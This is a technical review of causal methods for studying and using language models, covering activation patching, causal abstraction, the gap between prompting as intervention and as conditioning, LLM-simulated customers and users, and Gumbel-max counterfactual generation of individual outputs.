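Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the gap between the effects an interaction:

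Y(a, M(a)) − Y(b, M(a)) − Y(a, M(b)) + Y(b, M(b)).

It is −0.8 in the first row and +0.8 in the second. It is zero if the effects of the component and the other routes add up, and it tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations.

They measured both effects for every attention head in several models and compared the rankings. On a grammar task in which the prompts differed by one word, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. In another task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.92 when the second prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it differed more. In GPT-2 Medium, the prompts that differed more gave a correlation of only 0.15. How important a head looks can therefore depend on the direction of the patch and the choice of second prompt.

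Researchers often use such rankings to propose a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. To test it, they keep the circuit's activations from the original prompt and patch everything else. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of audio models, scores the result as

(circuit's score − second prompt's score) / (original score − second prompt's score).

If the original prompt scores 4, the second scores 1 and the circuit scores 3.4, the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the difference. When components interact, this figure can't be predicted from the effects of patching them one at a time. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 attention heads reduced performance on the name task less than patching only the 26 in the known circuit. That circuit includes backup heads, which have little effect until the main heads are removed.

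Patching can still show clearly where information travels. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses it to study how models plan rhymes. The researchers took pairs of opening lines that ended in different words, such as "doom" and "dread", copied activations from one run into the other at every layer, and counted how often the next line rhymed with the other word.

| Model | Patching the line's last word | Patching the line break after it |
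|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the last word at every layer is close to changing the word, so the first column mainly shows that the models can rhyme. The more informative second column shows that, in the largest Gemma model, the line break carries enough information about the rhyme to override the original word, which is still in the text. The low figures for the other two models don't rule out planning, because later tokens can still attend to the original word.

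Exhaustive patching is expensive, since every layer and position requires another run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A successful patch shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. Interchange interventions test a specific hypothesis about the computation. Stanford AI Lab explains them with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds two of the numbers, stores their sum in a hidden unit called L3, and then adds the third.

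1. Work through the hypothesis for the input 1, 3, 5. The first sum is 4 and the total is 9.
2. Do the same for 4, 5, 6. The first sum is 9 and the total is 15.
3. Return to 1, 3, 5, but replace the first sum with 9. The hypothesis now predicts 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on 1, 3, 5 with L3 set to its value from the run on 4, 5, 6, and check whether the output is 14.

If L3 stored only the first number, the network would output 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 instead. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted output. If the hypothesis predicts the output correctly on all inputs for every variable, it is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that its simple steps correctly summarise the effects of the network's states. Ordinary accuracy can't establish this, because a network might add perfectly and still fail the test if it combines the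 numbers in another way.

The researcher must also guess where in the network each variable is. A variable may not correspond to one unit, since networks often seem to represent a concept as a direction, a weighted combination of many activations. Distributed alignment search therefore uses training to find one or more directions for which the swap gives the predicted output, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

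### Directions that change the output misleadingly

A search that rewards changes in the output can find a direction the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how this happens with some algebra, and a state of two numbers (p, q) can illustrate it. In this example, prompt A gives the state (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Later layers ignore p, which differs between the prompts, but use q, which is 0 for both.

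Copying the whole state from A to B gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, because q is still 0. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 does change the output. The states of A and B have components 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to B's state, giving (0, 1). The output changes because q is now 1, a value that neither prompt produced.

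Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the name task. It seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. The same search method can also succeed. In a different part of the network, it found a direction that further experiments confirmed the model uses.

Tanyel and Ayvaz note that another group disputes the claim about an unused pathway. Makelov and colleagues describe an alternative, that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out. The example also fits this description, because patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes q by −1, and the two effects sum to zero, the effect of the whole patch. The patching results alone therefore don't show whether the pathway is unused or two signals cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely because it would have to occur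 in nearly every layer of a certain type between two communicating components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, and training that rewards large effects will favour such parts. On one film review task, patching a learned direction in the final state of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state.

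They then changed only the training goal, so that directions were trained to match the effect of patching the whole state instead of making the desired answer as probable as possible. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect of directions in the final state close to that of the whole state. In earlier layers, the original goal produced directions with larger effects than the whole state at most of the places tested, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction, unless the study also reports the effect of patching the whole state at the same place.

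### States that no prompt would produce

Ordinary patches can also create unnatural states, even if every number in them comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also measured the states produced by three common intervention methods and found that all three produced states that differed from natural ones.

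An improbable sentence in a model's reasoning is less of a problem in this respect than a patched state, because the network still computes its activations from the sentence, while a patched state may not correspond to any text.

An unnatural state does no harm to a claim about the output if the later layers ignore the unnatural part, but that part can also activate something that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural class A inputs activate only the first or second unit. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input can make the network answer "A", but for one of the two class B inputs it does so through the third unit. The patch does cause the answer, but it reveals little about how the network normally recognises class A.

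The altered state may also behave normally in the contexts tested and abnormally elsewhere. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the search to keep altered states close to natural states that have the intended values. In a small artificial task, this reduced the measured distance between the distributions of altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small amount of the same kind of training also brought the states closer without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

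### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match their claims to Pearl's three levels. Their examples cover most of the methods above.

| Level | Example | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy | Sentiment can be read from layer 12 | Layer 12 computes sentiment |
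| Intervention | Patching one attention head changes the name a model gives | The head affects the answer on the tested prompts | The head is *the* mechanism, or the result holds for all similar prompts |
| Counterfactual | On this run, the model would have answered "Rome" instead of "Paris" if layer 5 had had its Colosseum value | The change to layer 5 would have altered this answer | Layer 5 encodes location in general |

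They argue that patching can't establish the counterfactual claim without a causal model that specifies what else would have stayed the same. This seems too strict for claims about activations and next-token probabilities. As Stanford AI Lab points out, a network is a closed, deterministic system whose causal relationships we know in full. Its program is the causal model, so one patched run is enough to establish the counterfactual for that prompt. The requirement is more reasonable for claims about a concept such as location, because the program doesn't specify which activations represent it.

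Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models to see how often papers overstate their evidence. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording could imply a higher level than the method supported, most often when papers described a patching result with a word such as "encodes" or called a set of components "the circuit". Language models classified the claims and agreed with each other only moderately. The figure falls to 47 per cent if some of these words are read as convention rather than literally. Joshi and colleagues stress that it measures how readers might misinterpret papers, not how many findings are wrong.

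Even with better wording, researchers still have to find the right variables. In a sparse autoencoder, for instance, many different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Joshi and colleagues look to causal representation learning, which studies when data and assumptions are enough to recover the underlying variables. The usual goal is to recover them up to their order and scale, so that each learned feature corresponds to a single concept.

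Such guarantees require suitable variation in the data. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. It can learn separate features for sentiment and topic if sentiment sometimes changes without the topic, but no amount of data lets it separate them if they always change together. Even with a guarantee, the language model may never use the feature, so researchers still have to change it and see whether the output changes.

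## What the model infers from a prompt about the world

Researchers usually change a prompt to learn about the model, but some do it to learn about the world. For instance, they tell a model to act as a shopper and then raise the price of cola in the prompt. This intervenes on the text that the model receives, and seems also to intervene on the price in the shop that the text describes. But the model may infer other things about the shop from the new price, in which case more than the price changes in the imagined shop.

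In the barometer example's weather records, a storm follows a low reading with probability 0.65, but if somebody holds the needle low, the probability is only 0.26. Suppose a model has learned these records perfectly, and we type "The barometer is low today. Will there be a storm?" It answers "yes" with probability 0.65, because it was trained to say "yes" as often as storms follow low readings. Since this is the whole prompt, the probability is the same whether we send the prompt ourselves or find it in a log. So even when we intervene on the prompt, the model's answer matches the probability of a storm after an observed low reading, not after somebody holds the needle low.

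A model can still give the right answer about an intervention if the text describes one. Given the prompt "I am holding the needle down with my finger", for example, a model that has learned how barometers work may answer 0.26. The problem arises when a prompt gives a value without indicating how it came about.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) discusses a general version of this problem. Whenever an experiment seems to refute a causal model, a defender can reply that the experimenter carried out a different intervention from the one intended. With a language model, we can check for this by asking about something the intended intervention should leave unchanged. If changing the stated barometer reading also changes the model's answer about the air pressure, the edit changed more than the reading.

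### Two readings of an opening sentence

*A Tale of Two Structures* treats a prompt as a do-query, a question about what would follow if someone imposed the prompt on a text as its opening. In the paper's example, documents are about either the weather or fairy tales, and they start with one of three equally common openings. Observing an opening changes the probability that a document is about the weather, but imposing one leaves that probability at 75 per cent, the overall share of weather documents.

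| Opening | Weather, if we condition | Weather, if we intervene |
|---|---|---|
| "It is a sunny day" | 50% | 75% |
| "It is a lovely sunny day" | 85% | 75% |
| "It is raining" | 90% | 75% |

The paper suggests that the difference might make generated articles less like human ones, because people settle on a topic before they write, while a model has to infer it from the opening. If so, telling the model more about the article should help, but it did not always do so in a collection of over 240,000 generated articles. On one measure of how predictability varies through a text, articles written from a summary were less like human ones than articles written from a list of keywords.

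I don't think the do-query reading fits ordinary writing, because it discards everything the opening suggests about the topic. A person who typed "It is raining" would get a fairy tale 25 per cent of the time instead of 10. People who type an opening usually have a topic in mind, just as the people who wrote the training documents did. They are like the experimenter who looks up the pressure before setting the dial, and the conditional distribution is the right one for them.

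### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

A model can make a similar mistake about its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

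The model predicts the expert well. At first it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because the expert always opens the box with the prize.

Now let the model choose. It has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it conditions on its own choice as it did on the expert's, the choice seems to reveal the location:

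P(prize | opens box 1) = P(prize is in box 1 | opens box 1) = 1.

It would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the arrow from the location to the choice, and the location stays as uncertain as before:

P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = P(prize is in box 1) = 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. It disappears if the model's input includes the prize's location, because the choice then adds no information about it. It would not be a mistake if opening a box caused the prize to appear there. The records are consistent with that possibility too, so the correct calculation depends on knowing whether the prize's location affects the choice or the choice affects the location.

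Over several turns, the error can build on itself. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a model that imitates the expert begins with machine 3 and wins nothing. We can multiply the probability of the play by the probability of the loss:

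- If machine 3 is the best, this gives 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.
- If one of the other four is the best, it gives 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075.

By this calculation, the probability that machine 3 is the best is 0.15/(0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or 1/3. It has risen from 1/5 after a loss. If we treat the play as an intervention, we drop the factors 0.6 and 0.1, and the probability is 0.25/(0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 0.08.

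Ortega and colleagues simulated six runs of 20 plays, with machine 1 as the best. In three runs, the model conditioned on its own plays. It played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds of one run, mostly played machine 2 in another, and settled on machine 1 only in the third. In the other three runs, the model treated its plays as interventions, and it mostly played machine 1 by the end of each. These runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to show how often conditioning leads to the wrong machine.

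For language models, they write the problem as an inequality. If a user supplies the first and third words and the model supplies the second, then

P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ≠ P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃).

For a fixed network, intervening on a text prefix is still equivalent to conditioning on it. The two differ for the people whose writing the network learned from, because a person's earlier words carry information about what that person knows or intends. Words that the model sampled carry no such information, but the network processes both in the same way.

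This does no harm when the model writes the whole document. The records contain stories in which a character opens box 1 and finds the prize, and the model will produce such stories with the right frequency. It does harm when the next part comes from a real box or a user. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks.

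### Training a model to discount its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose to correct the mistake during training:

1. Draw a hidden arrangement at random and show it to the expert but not to the model.
2. Have the model assign a probability to each action, sample one and carry it out.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at that point, and penalise the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action.
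4. Let the environment respond to the model's own action, and penalise the model in the same way for its prediction of the response.

Step 3 is called counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action is not the one that took place, and step 4 is called factual teaching. With the two boxes, the model chooses at random and finds as many frogs as prizes, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2 without anyone having to program the rules for interventions into it.

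The method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. If the expert in the record opens box 1 and the model opens box 2, the record doesn't show what happens next. Using the continuation from another record, in which an expert opened box 2, would bring back the original error, because the prize was in box 2 on that occasion. More records of the same kind would not help, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues described the problem as open. Chat models add a further difficulty because any word might come from the user or the model, and training has to cover both cases.

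They also describe conditions that limit the error. When the text reveals the hidden factor, as a detailed request often reveals what a user wants, the model has little left to infer wrongly from its own words. Methods from control theory and reinforcement learning normally avoid the error because they treat an action as chosen from outside rather than as evidence about the hidden factor.

### Simulated shoppers

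Several companies now sell market research that uses language models to simulate customers. Gui and Toubia (*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, 2025) tested whether such a simulation can show how price affects demand. They priced 40 supermarket products at 11 levels each, from zero to twice the regular price. For each product and price, they sampled 50 responses from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

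The model was first asked to fill in other facts about the situation. When the stated price was higher, it also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a longer time until the product expired.

Gui and Toubia next asked the model whether the customer would buy the product. They put the same question to 1,000 people from a representative US sample, excluding 9, and showed each person all 40 products at random prices. People bought less as the price rose, but the simulated demand curve was an inverted U, so over part of the range, raising the price made the model more likely to predict a purchase. The curve kept this shape when they left out the price of zero, which is unusual enough to distort a model's answers by itself.

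The inferred facts could explain the odd demand curve. In real shops, a product may be cheap because it is about to expire or because everything in the shop is cheap, and both are reasons not to buy it at that price. The shifts in these background facts fit the curve well, but finding both in the same model doesn't prove that one caused the other.

Not every such inference is a mistake. A real shopper who sees milk at a tenth of its usual price may suspect that it is about to spoil, and this suspicion is part of how the price affects the purchase. But today's price can't change what the shopper paid last month, so an inference about last month's price is not part of that effect.

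Stating more of the background in the prompt can help, but it can also introduce new errors. When Gui and Toubia described the customer's demographics, the curve improved but still differed from the human one. When they also fixed the price of a rival product, simulated customers were more consistent than real shoppers, buying Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more.

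Gui and Toubia also added customer characteristics in twelve stages, from 14 variables to 30. The error fell at first, then rose. They suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. Analysts of human data don't face this problem because they adjust for a rival's price after people have decided, whereas a price added to a prompt becomes part of what the simulated customer considers.

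### Telling the model how the price was set

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. "The product is priced at $3. Do you buy it?" could mean "What does a customer do when the price *happens* to be $3?" or "What does a customer do when somebody *sets* it to $3?" These questions have different answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt. Extra detail can add to the ambiguity. If the prompt also mentions an article about sugar and a soda tax, it is less clear which of these the researcher is varying.

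They therefore recommend "unblinding", which means telling the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price is drawn uniformly at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. This reduced the error in every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The reductions ranged from 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

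They also trained GPT-4o mini on the human survey, with and without an explanation of the design, and tested it on product groups left out of the training. In some versions they added Amazon purchase records, which came from ordinary shopping rather than an experiment. The table gives the average absolute error in purchase probability.

| Extra training | Design hidden in the test | Design revealed in the test |
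|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, design hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design revealed | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, design hidden | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design revealed | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Revealing the design helps in every row, and it helps most when the training data mix experimental and ordinary purchases. But the untrained model in the first row did very badly with the design hidden. Always answering 0.5 would have beaten it, since that answer can never be off by more than 0.5. Even with the design revealed, its error was about 40 percentage points. Training on real answers to the same kind of question reduced the error far more than revealing the design did.

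The comparison also changes two things at once. The revised prompt says that the price is random, and it gives the model the role of an expert in predicting customers instead of a customer. Some of the improvement may come from the new role. A third prompt, with the expert's role but no mention of the random price, would separate the two effects. The error figures also can't show whether the model still changes the customer's past purchases when it knows that the price is random.

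### Simulated users who change with the treatment

Models newer than GPT-4o mini also change the background. In *The Illusion of Intervention* (May 2026), Lin, Yun and colleagues studied simulated users in six models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B. They are concerned that a short description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and that the model fills in the rest after it is given the treatment.

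Write L for the attributes in the description, X for everything about the person, A for the treatment and Y for the response. In a randomized trial, people exist before they receive a treatment, so the mix of people is the same for every value a:

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | a, X, L] P(X | L).

In the simulation, the mix can depend on the treatment:

E[Y | a, L] = Σ E[Y | a, X, L] P(X | a, L).

Both sums run over all the people who fit the description. They differ only in their weights, just as the adjustment formula differs from plain conditioning. Giving every simulated user both treatments does not remove the difference, because the model fills in the missing attributes separately for each treatment.

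Lin and colleagues describe a test comparing a technical health coach with a more general one. A technical conversation may lead the model to simulate a serious athlete. Suppose athletes rate the technical coach 6 out of 10 and the general coach 5, while casual exercisers rate them 9 and 8. Both groups prefer the technical coach by one point, but the general coach can score higher in the simulation if the model simulates an athlete for the technical coach (6) and a casual exerciser for the general one (8).

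| Coach | Share simulated as athletes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 80% | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 |
| General | 20% | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 |

The technical coach seems worse by 0.8 points. Lin and colleagues show that, when the two treatments are equally common, the true effect equals the observed effect minus the average bias from the change in population. With either coach, raising the share of athletes from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the rating by 1.8 points, so the true effect is −0.8 − (−1.8) = 1.0 points.

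### Detecting and reducing the drift

A researcher can't observe everything the model has filled in about a simulated user, but can ask about parts of it. Lin and colleagues use negative controls, which are outcomes the treatment could not affect in real people. For example, a conversation with a coach can't change someone's race, so if simulated users report their race differently after different conversations, the model is simulating different people.

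For a negative control Z, they measure the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|.

If 60 per cent of simulated users are citizens after one treatment and 35 per cent after the other, the distance is 0.25. When the distance is too large, the procedure adds detail to the descriptions:

1. After each treatment, ask the simulated user further questions, such as their religion or how often they worry about crime.
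2. Pool the answers from both treatments and pick one at random for each question.
3. Add it to that user's description under *both* treatments.
4. Start new conversations and measure the distance again, until it is small enough or the budget runs out.

Pooling gives the answers from each treatment equal weight. Lin and colleagues say this matches a randomized trial with equal groups, but the mix of people in a trial doesn't depend on how many receive each treatment. If only 10 per cent of the relevant people would normally use the technical coach, the population in the example contains 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 per cent athletes, but pooling gives 50 per cent. Pooling would therefore distort the average effect if athletes and casual exercisers responded differently to the change of coach. Asking the questions before the treatment would avoid the problem.

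They tested the procedure in three settings. In the first, a survey, simulated respondents read a statement calling border security a high or low priority, then gave their view on reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, simulated people talked to an assistant that described a book or a film with a positive or negative bias, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Most models simulated 100 people, with 30 trials for each. Gemini 3 Flash simulated only 10, with 5 trials each.

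| Setting | Distance before adjustment | Change with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration survey | Similar in most models, but much larger in Gemma-3-4B | Fell overall, after an initial rise in several models |
| Books | Substantial, and very different between models | Fell clearly in Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B |
| Films | Very small in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, larger in others | Fell clearly in Gemma-4-31B and both versions of Qwen3-30B |

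Most of the cases where adjustment made little difference came from GPT-OSS-20B. In the survey, the distance for Gemma-3 and Qwen3 initially rose when the descriptions began to include region, income, education and marital status, the kind of facts researchers usually put in a persona. Adding religion tended to reduce the distance, and adding questions closely related to the topic reduced it further.

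The estimated treatment effects also changed during the first few rounds and then stabilized, which is good evidence that the original estimates depended on unstated attributes. This doesn't show that the final estimates are correct, because Lin and colleagues examine whether the simulated groups are comparable, not whether they respond as real people would.

Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from a conversation. The film results fit this idea, but in the survey the smallest model had by far the largest distance.

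Because the distances can't be negative, random variation inflates them, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, two batches of 30 trials will differ by about 0.10 on average even if nothing has changed, and two batches of 5 will differ by about 0.25. If a fuller description makes 95 per cent of the answers the same, the figure for 30 trials falls to about 0.04. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from answers becoming more predictable.

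Some of the negative controls are also doubtful. Besides citizenship and race, the survey used the respondent's views on other issues, such as terrorism, and a statement that cites national security might well lead a real person to give terrorism a higher priority. A change in the respondent's race is much harder to explain as an effect of the statement.

### Records that reverse the answer

Some prompts contain evidence about cause and effect that the model must interpret. Xun (2026) studied this in *Evidence-Type Competition* using Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the overall data reverses once we account for another variable. Xun generated artificial worlds in which raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes high values of X go with low values of Y.

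The models were small transformers with about 25 million parameters, trained from scratch on numerical records rather than ordinary language. Each prompt contained some records from one world and ended with a question about what value Y would take if somebody set X to a given number. Some records were observational, while others, called probes, showed what happened after an intervention on X. All the training questions were about interventions.

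| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and probes | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Probes only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Each row covers the same 50 worlds with a separately trained model. The four reversals in the last row are about as many as chance would produce, because even perfect inference from a few noisy probes would sometimes get the direction wrong.

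A difference in training doesn't fully explain the result. The model trained on mixed records gave the right direction in 7 of 9 worlds when Xun removed the observational records from its prompt. As Xun added them back, reversals rose from 1 with one observational record to 3 with two and 11 with four, in the 37 worlds where every version gave usable output. Replacing the numbers in those records with zeros removed most of the reversals, so their content mattered, not just their format.

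Activation patching gave consistent results. Xun took a run with zeros in place of the observational records and copied its activations, only at those positions, into a run with the real records. Doing this in the early layers was enough to undo the reversal.

An important weakness is that X raised Y in every training and test world, so a model that always answered "up" would have scored 50 out of 50. On 27 outside problems in which the true effect was negative, the model trained on probes alone gave a positive effect in 24. When Xun retrained the models on worlds with effects in both directions, the model trained only on probes learned to infer the direction from them, while the one also trained on observational records showed almost no effect in either direction. The finding that observational records interfere with probes therefore looks better supported than the finding that they reverse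 the answer.

A result from time-series forecasting models also suggests that the kind of training matters. *DoTime* (2026) gave the value set by an intervention to two models trained on observational data and one trained on interventions. Only the model trained on interventions predicted the direction of change better for interventions than for observations, by 8 percentage points. But one of the observational models was the most accurate of the three on interventions, so a model can predict their effects well without treating them differently from observations.

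Large language models have at least learned to write about the difference between correlation and causation. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), four models avoided treating a correlation as a cause in 92 to 100 per cent of answers to academic questions. When the same statistics appeared in a request for practical advice, the figure was 7 to 18 per cent. A one-sentence request to reconsider the judgement in terms of causal relationships raised it to between 71 and 100 per cent. The wording alone determined whether the models applied the distinction, although a cautious answer is not the same as a correct estimate.

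### When the user wants the inference

People usually want a model to infer the background. If a doctor's notes say that a patient takes insulin, the model should conclude that the patient probably has diabetes and advise accordingly. But if the doctor asks what would happen if a patient *were given* insulin, the same conclusion could be dangerous, because the drug is evidence of diabetes only when somebody prescribed it for the disease.

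Gui and Toubia likewise note that the associations in their simulation would help a researcher who wants to know how prices vary together in real shops. A shopper who asks why a yoghurt costs a fifth of its normal price also needs an answer that takes the expiry date into account. But a manager who plans to cut the price of fresh yoghurt needs the expiry date to stay the same, and should say so in the prompt.

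The health coach example shows that even a company may need both figures. If users choose their own coach, and athletes choose the technical one as often as in the simulation, the company should expect ratings of 6.6 and 7.4. But if it has to pick one coach for everybody, those ratings would lead it to choose the wrong one.

Suppose a woman's name in a loan application leads a model to assume a lower income and recommend refusal. In an audit of the model, that assumption is part of the name's effect on the recommendation, and adjusting for it would hide some of the harm to the applicant. If the model were instead being used to simulate how applicants behave, the assumption would be an error that should be removed.

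## Counterfactuals for a single output

Suppose a bank refuses Anna a loan on a model's recommendation, and she asks whether the model would have recommended approval if her name had been Andrew. We can run the model a thousand times on each version of the application and compare the approval rates. But Anna is asking about the one run that decided her case, and the random draws in that run may have led to the refusal.

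If a model wrote y after prompt x, its counterfactual output for another prompt, x*, is what it would have written on that occasion had the prompt been x*. This is a question on the third level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. The equality between intervening and conditioning gives the distribution of replies to x* over all occasions, but that distribution isn't conditioned on the model having written y this time, which may be evidence about the sampling noise.

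### Blue or red

Suppose a model names its favourite colour in one token. Given prompt x, it answers "blue" with probability 0.6 and "red" with probability 0.4. Given prompt x*, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The model received x and answered "red". Would it have answered "blue" if the prompt had been x*?

If we simply run the model on x*, it will answer "blue" with probability 0.7. The probability would be the same if the original answer had been "blue".

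We can also try to use the original answer. Suppose the sampler draws a number N uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks "blue" if N is below the probability of "blue". Since it picked "red", N must have been at least 0.6. With the same N, it would have picked "blue" after x* only if N was between 0.6 and 0.7. That is a quarter of the remaining range, so the counterfactual probability of "blue" is 0.25. If the original answer had been "blue", N would have been below 0.6, and the sampler would certainly have picked "blue" again.

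A more unusual sampler might use the same rule for x but pick "blue" after x* whenever N is at least 0.3. It would also produce "blue" 70 per cent of the time after x*, but it would give different counterfactuals.

| How the two answers are related | "Blue" after x*, if we observed "blue" | "Blue" after x*, if we observed "red" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same N, same rule | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 |
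| Fresh noise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Same N, "blue" at the other end | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 |

We cannot determine which row is correct from experiments on prompts alone. Each run receives one prompt, so we never see the answers to x and x* with the same noise, and all three rows give the same frequencies for each prompt. Beckers describes a case in which the counterfactual probability can be anything from 0 to 1. That would happen here if "blue" had probability 0.3 after x and 0.4 after x*, and the model had answered "blue" to x.

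### Gumbel-max sampling

To get a definite answer, we have to specify how the sampler turns noise into tokens. Two groups independently chose a method called Gumbel-max: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. It uses a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary:

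1. For each token, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise value −ln(−ln u). Values produced in this way follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
2. Add each token's noise value to the logarithm of its probability.
3. Pick the token with the largest sum.

This picks each token with the probability the model gave it. To find the counterfactual output, we compute the probabilities after the new prompt, add the *same* noise values to their logarithms, and again pick the token with the largest sum. In the example below, the answer changes from "red" to "blue".

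| Token | Noise | Sum after x | Sum after x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.31 | −0.51 + 0.31 = −0.20 | −0.36 + 0.31 = −0.05 |
| Red | 1.02 | −0.92 + 1.02 = 0.10 | −1.20 + 1.02 = −0.18 |

For a longer reply, the sampler draws new noise values at each position, and the counterfactual run reuses them at the same positions.

If we control the software, we can record the noise. Chatzi and colleagues save the random number generator's state at every step and regenerate the noise from it, which takes far less memory than storing a value for every token in the vocabulary. Restarting the generator from its original seed would not work for a change in the middle of a reply, because it would reuse the first position's noise at a later position.

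If nobody recorded the noise, we can infer what it might have been. Ravfogel and colleagues do this separately for each position in the observed text:

1. Draw a value for the winning sum from a Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw a sum for every other token, allowing only values below the winning one.
3. Subtract the logarithm of each token's probability from its sum, which leaves the noise.

Suppose we know only that the model answered "red" after x. We might draw 0.10 for the sum of "red" and −0.20 for the sum of "blue". Subtracting the log-probabilities after x gives the noise values in the table, 1.02 and 0.31. With these values, the model would have answered "blue" after x*. Another draw might give "red". Over many draws, the answer after x* is "blue" 25 per cent of the time, as with the single number N.

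The inference assumes that a Gumbel-max sampler produced the text. If the real software worked differently, the inferred noise never existed.

### Counterfactual stability

Both groups chose Gumbel-max largely because it has a property called counterfactual stability. If the model wrote y after x, a different output y′ can take its place after x* only if

P(y′ | x*) / P(y′ | x) > P(y | x*) / P(y | x).

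In other words, y′ can replace y only if the probability of y′ has been multiplied by a larger factor. In the colour example, the factor is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, for "blue" and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for "red", so "blue" can replace "red" but not the reverse. Gumbel-max satisfies the condition because the noise stays the same, so the token that had the largest sum can be overtaken only by one whose log-probability has risen by more.

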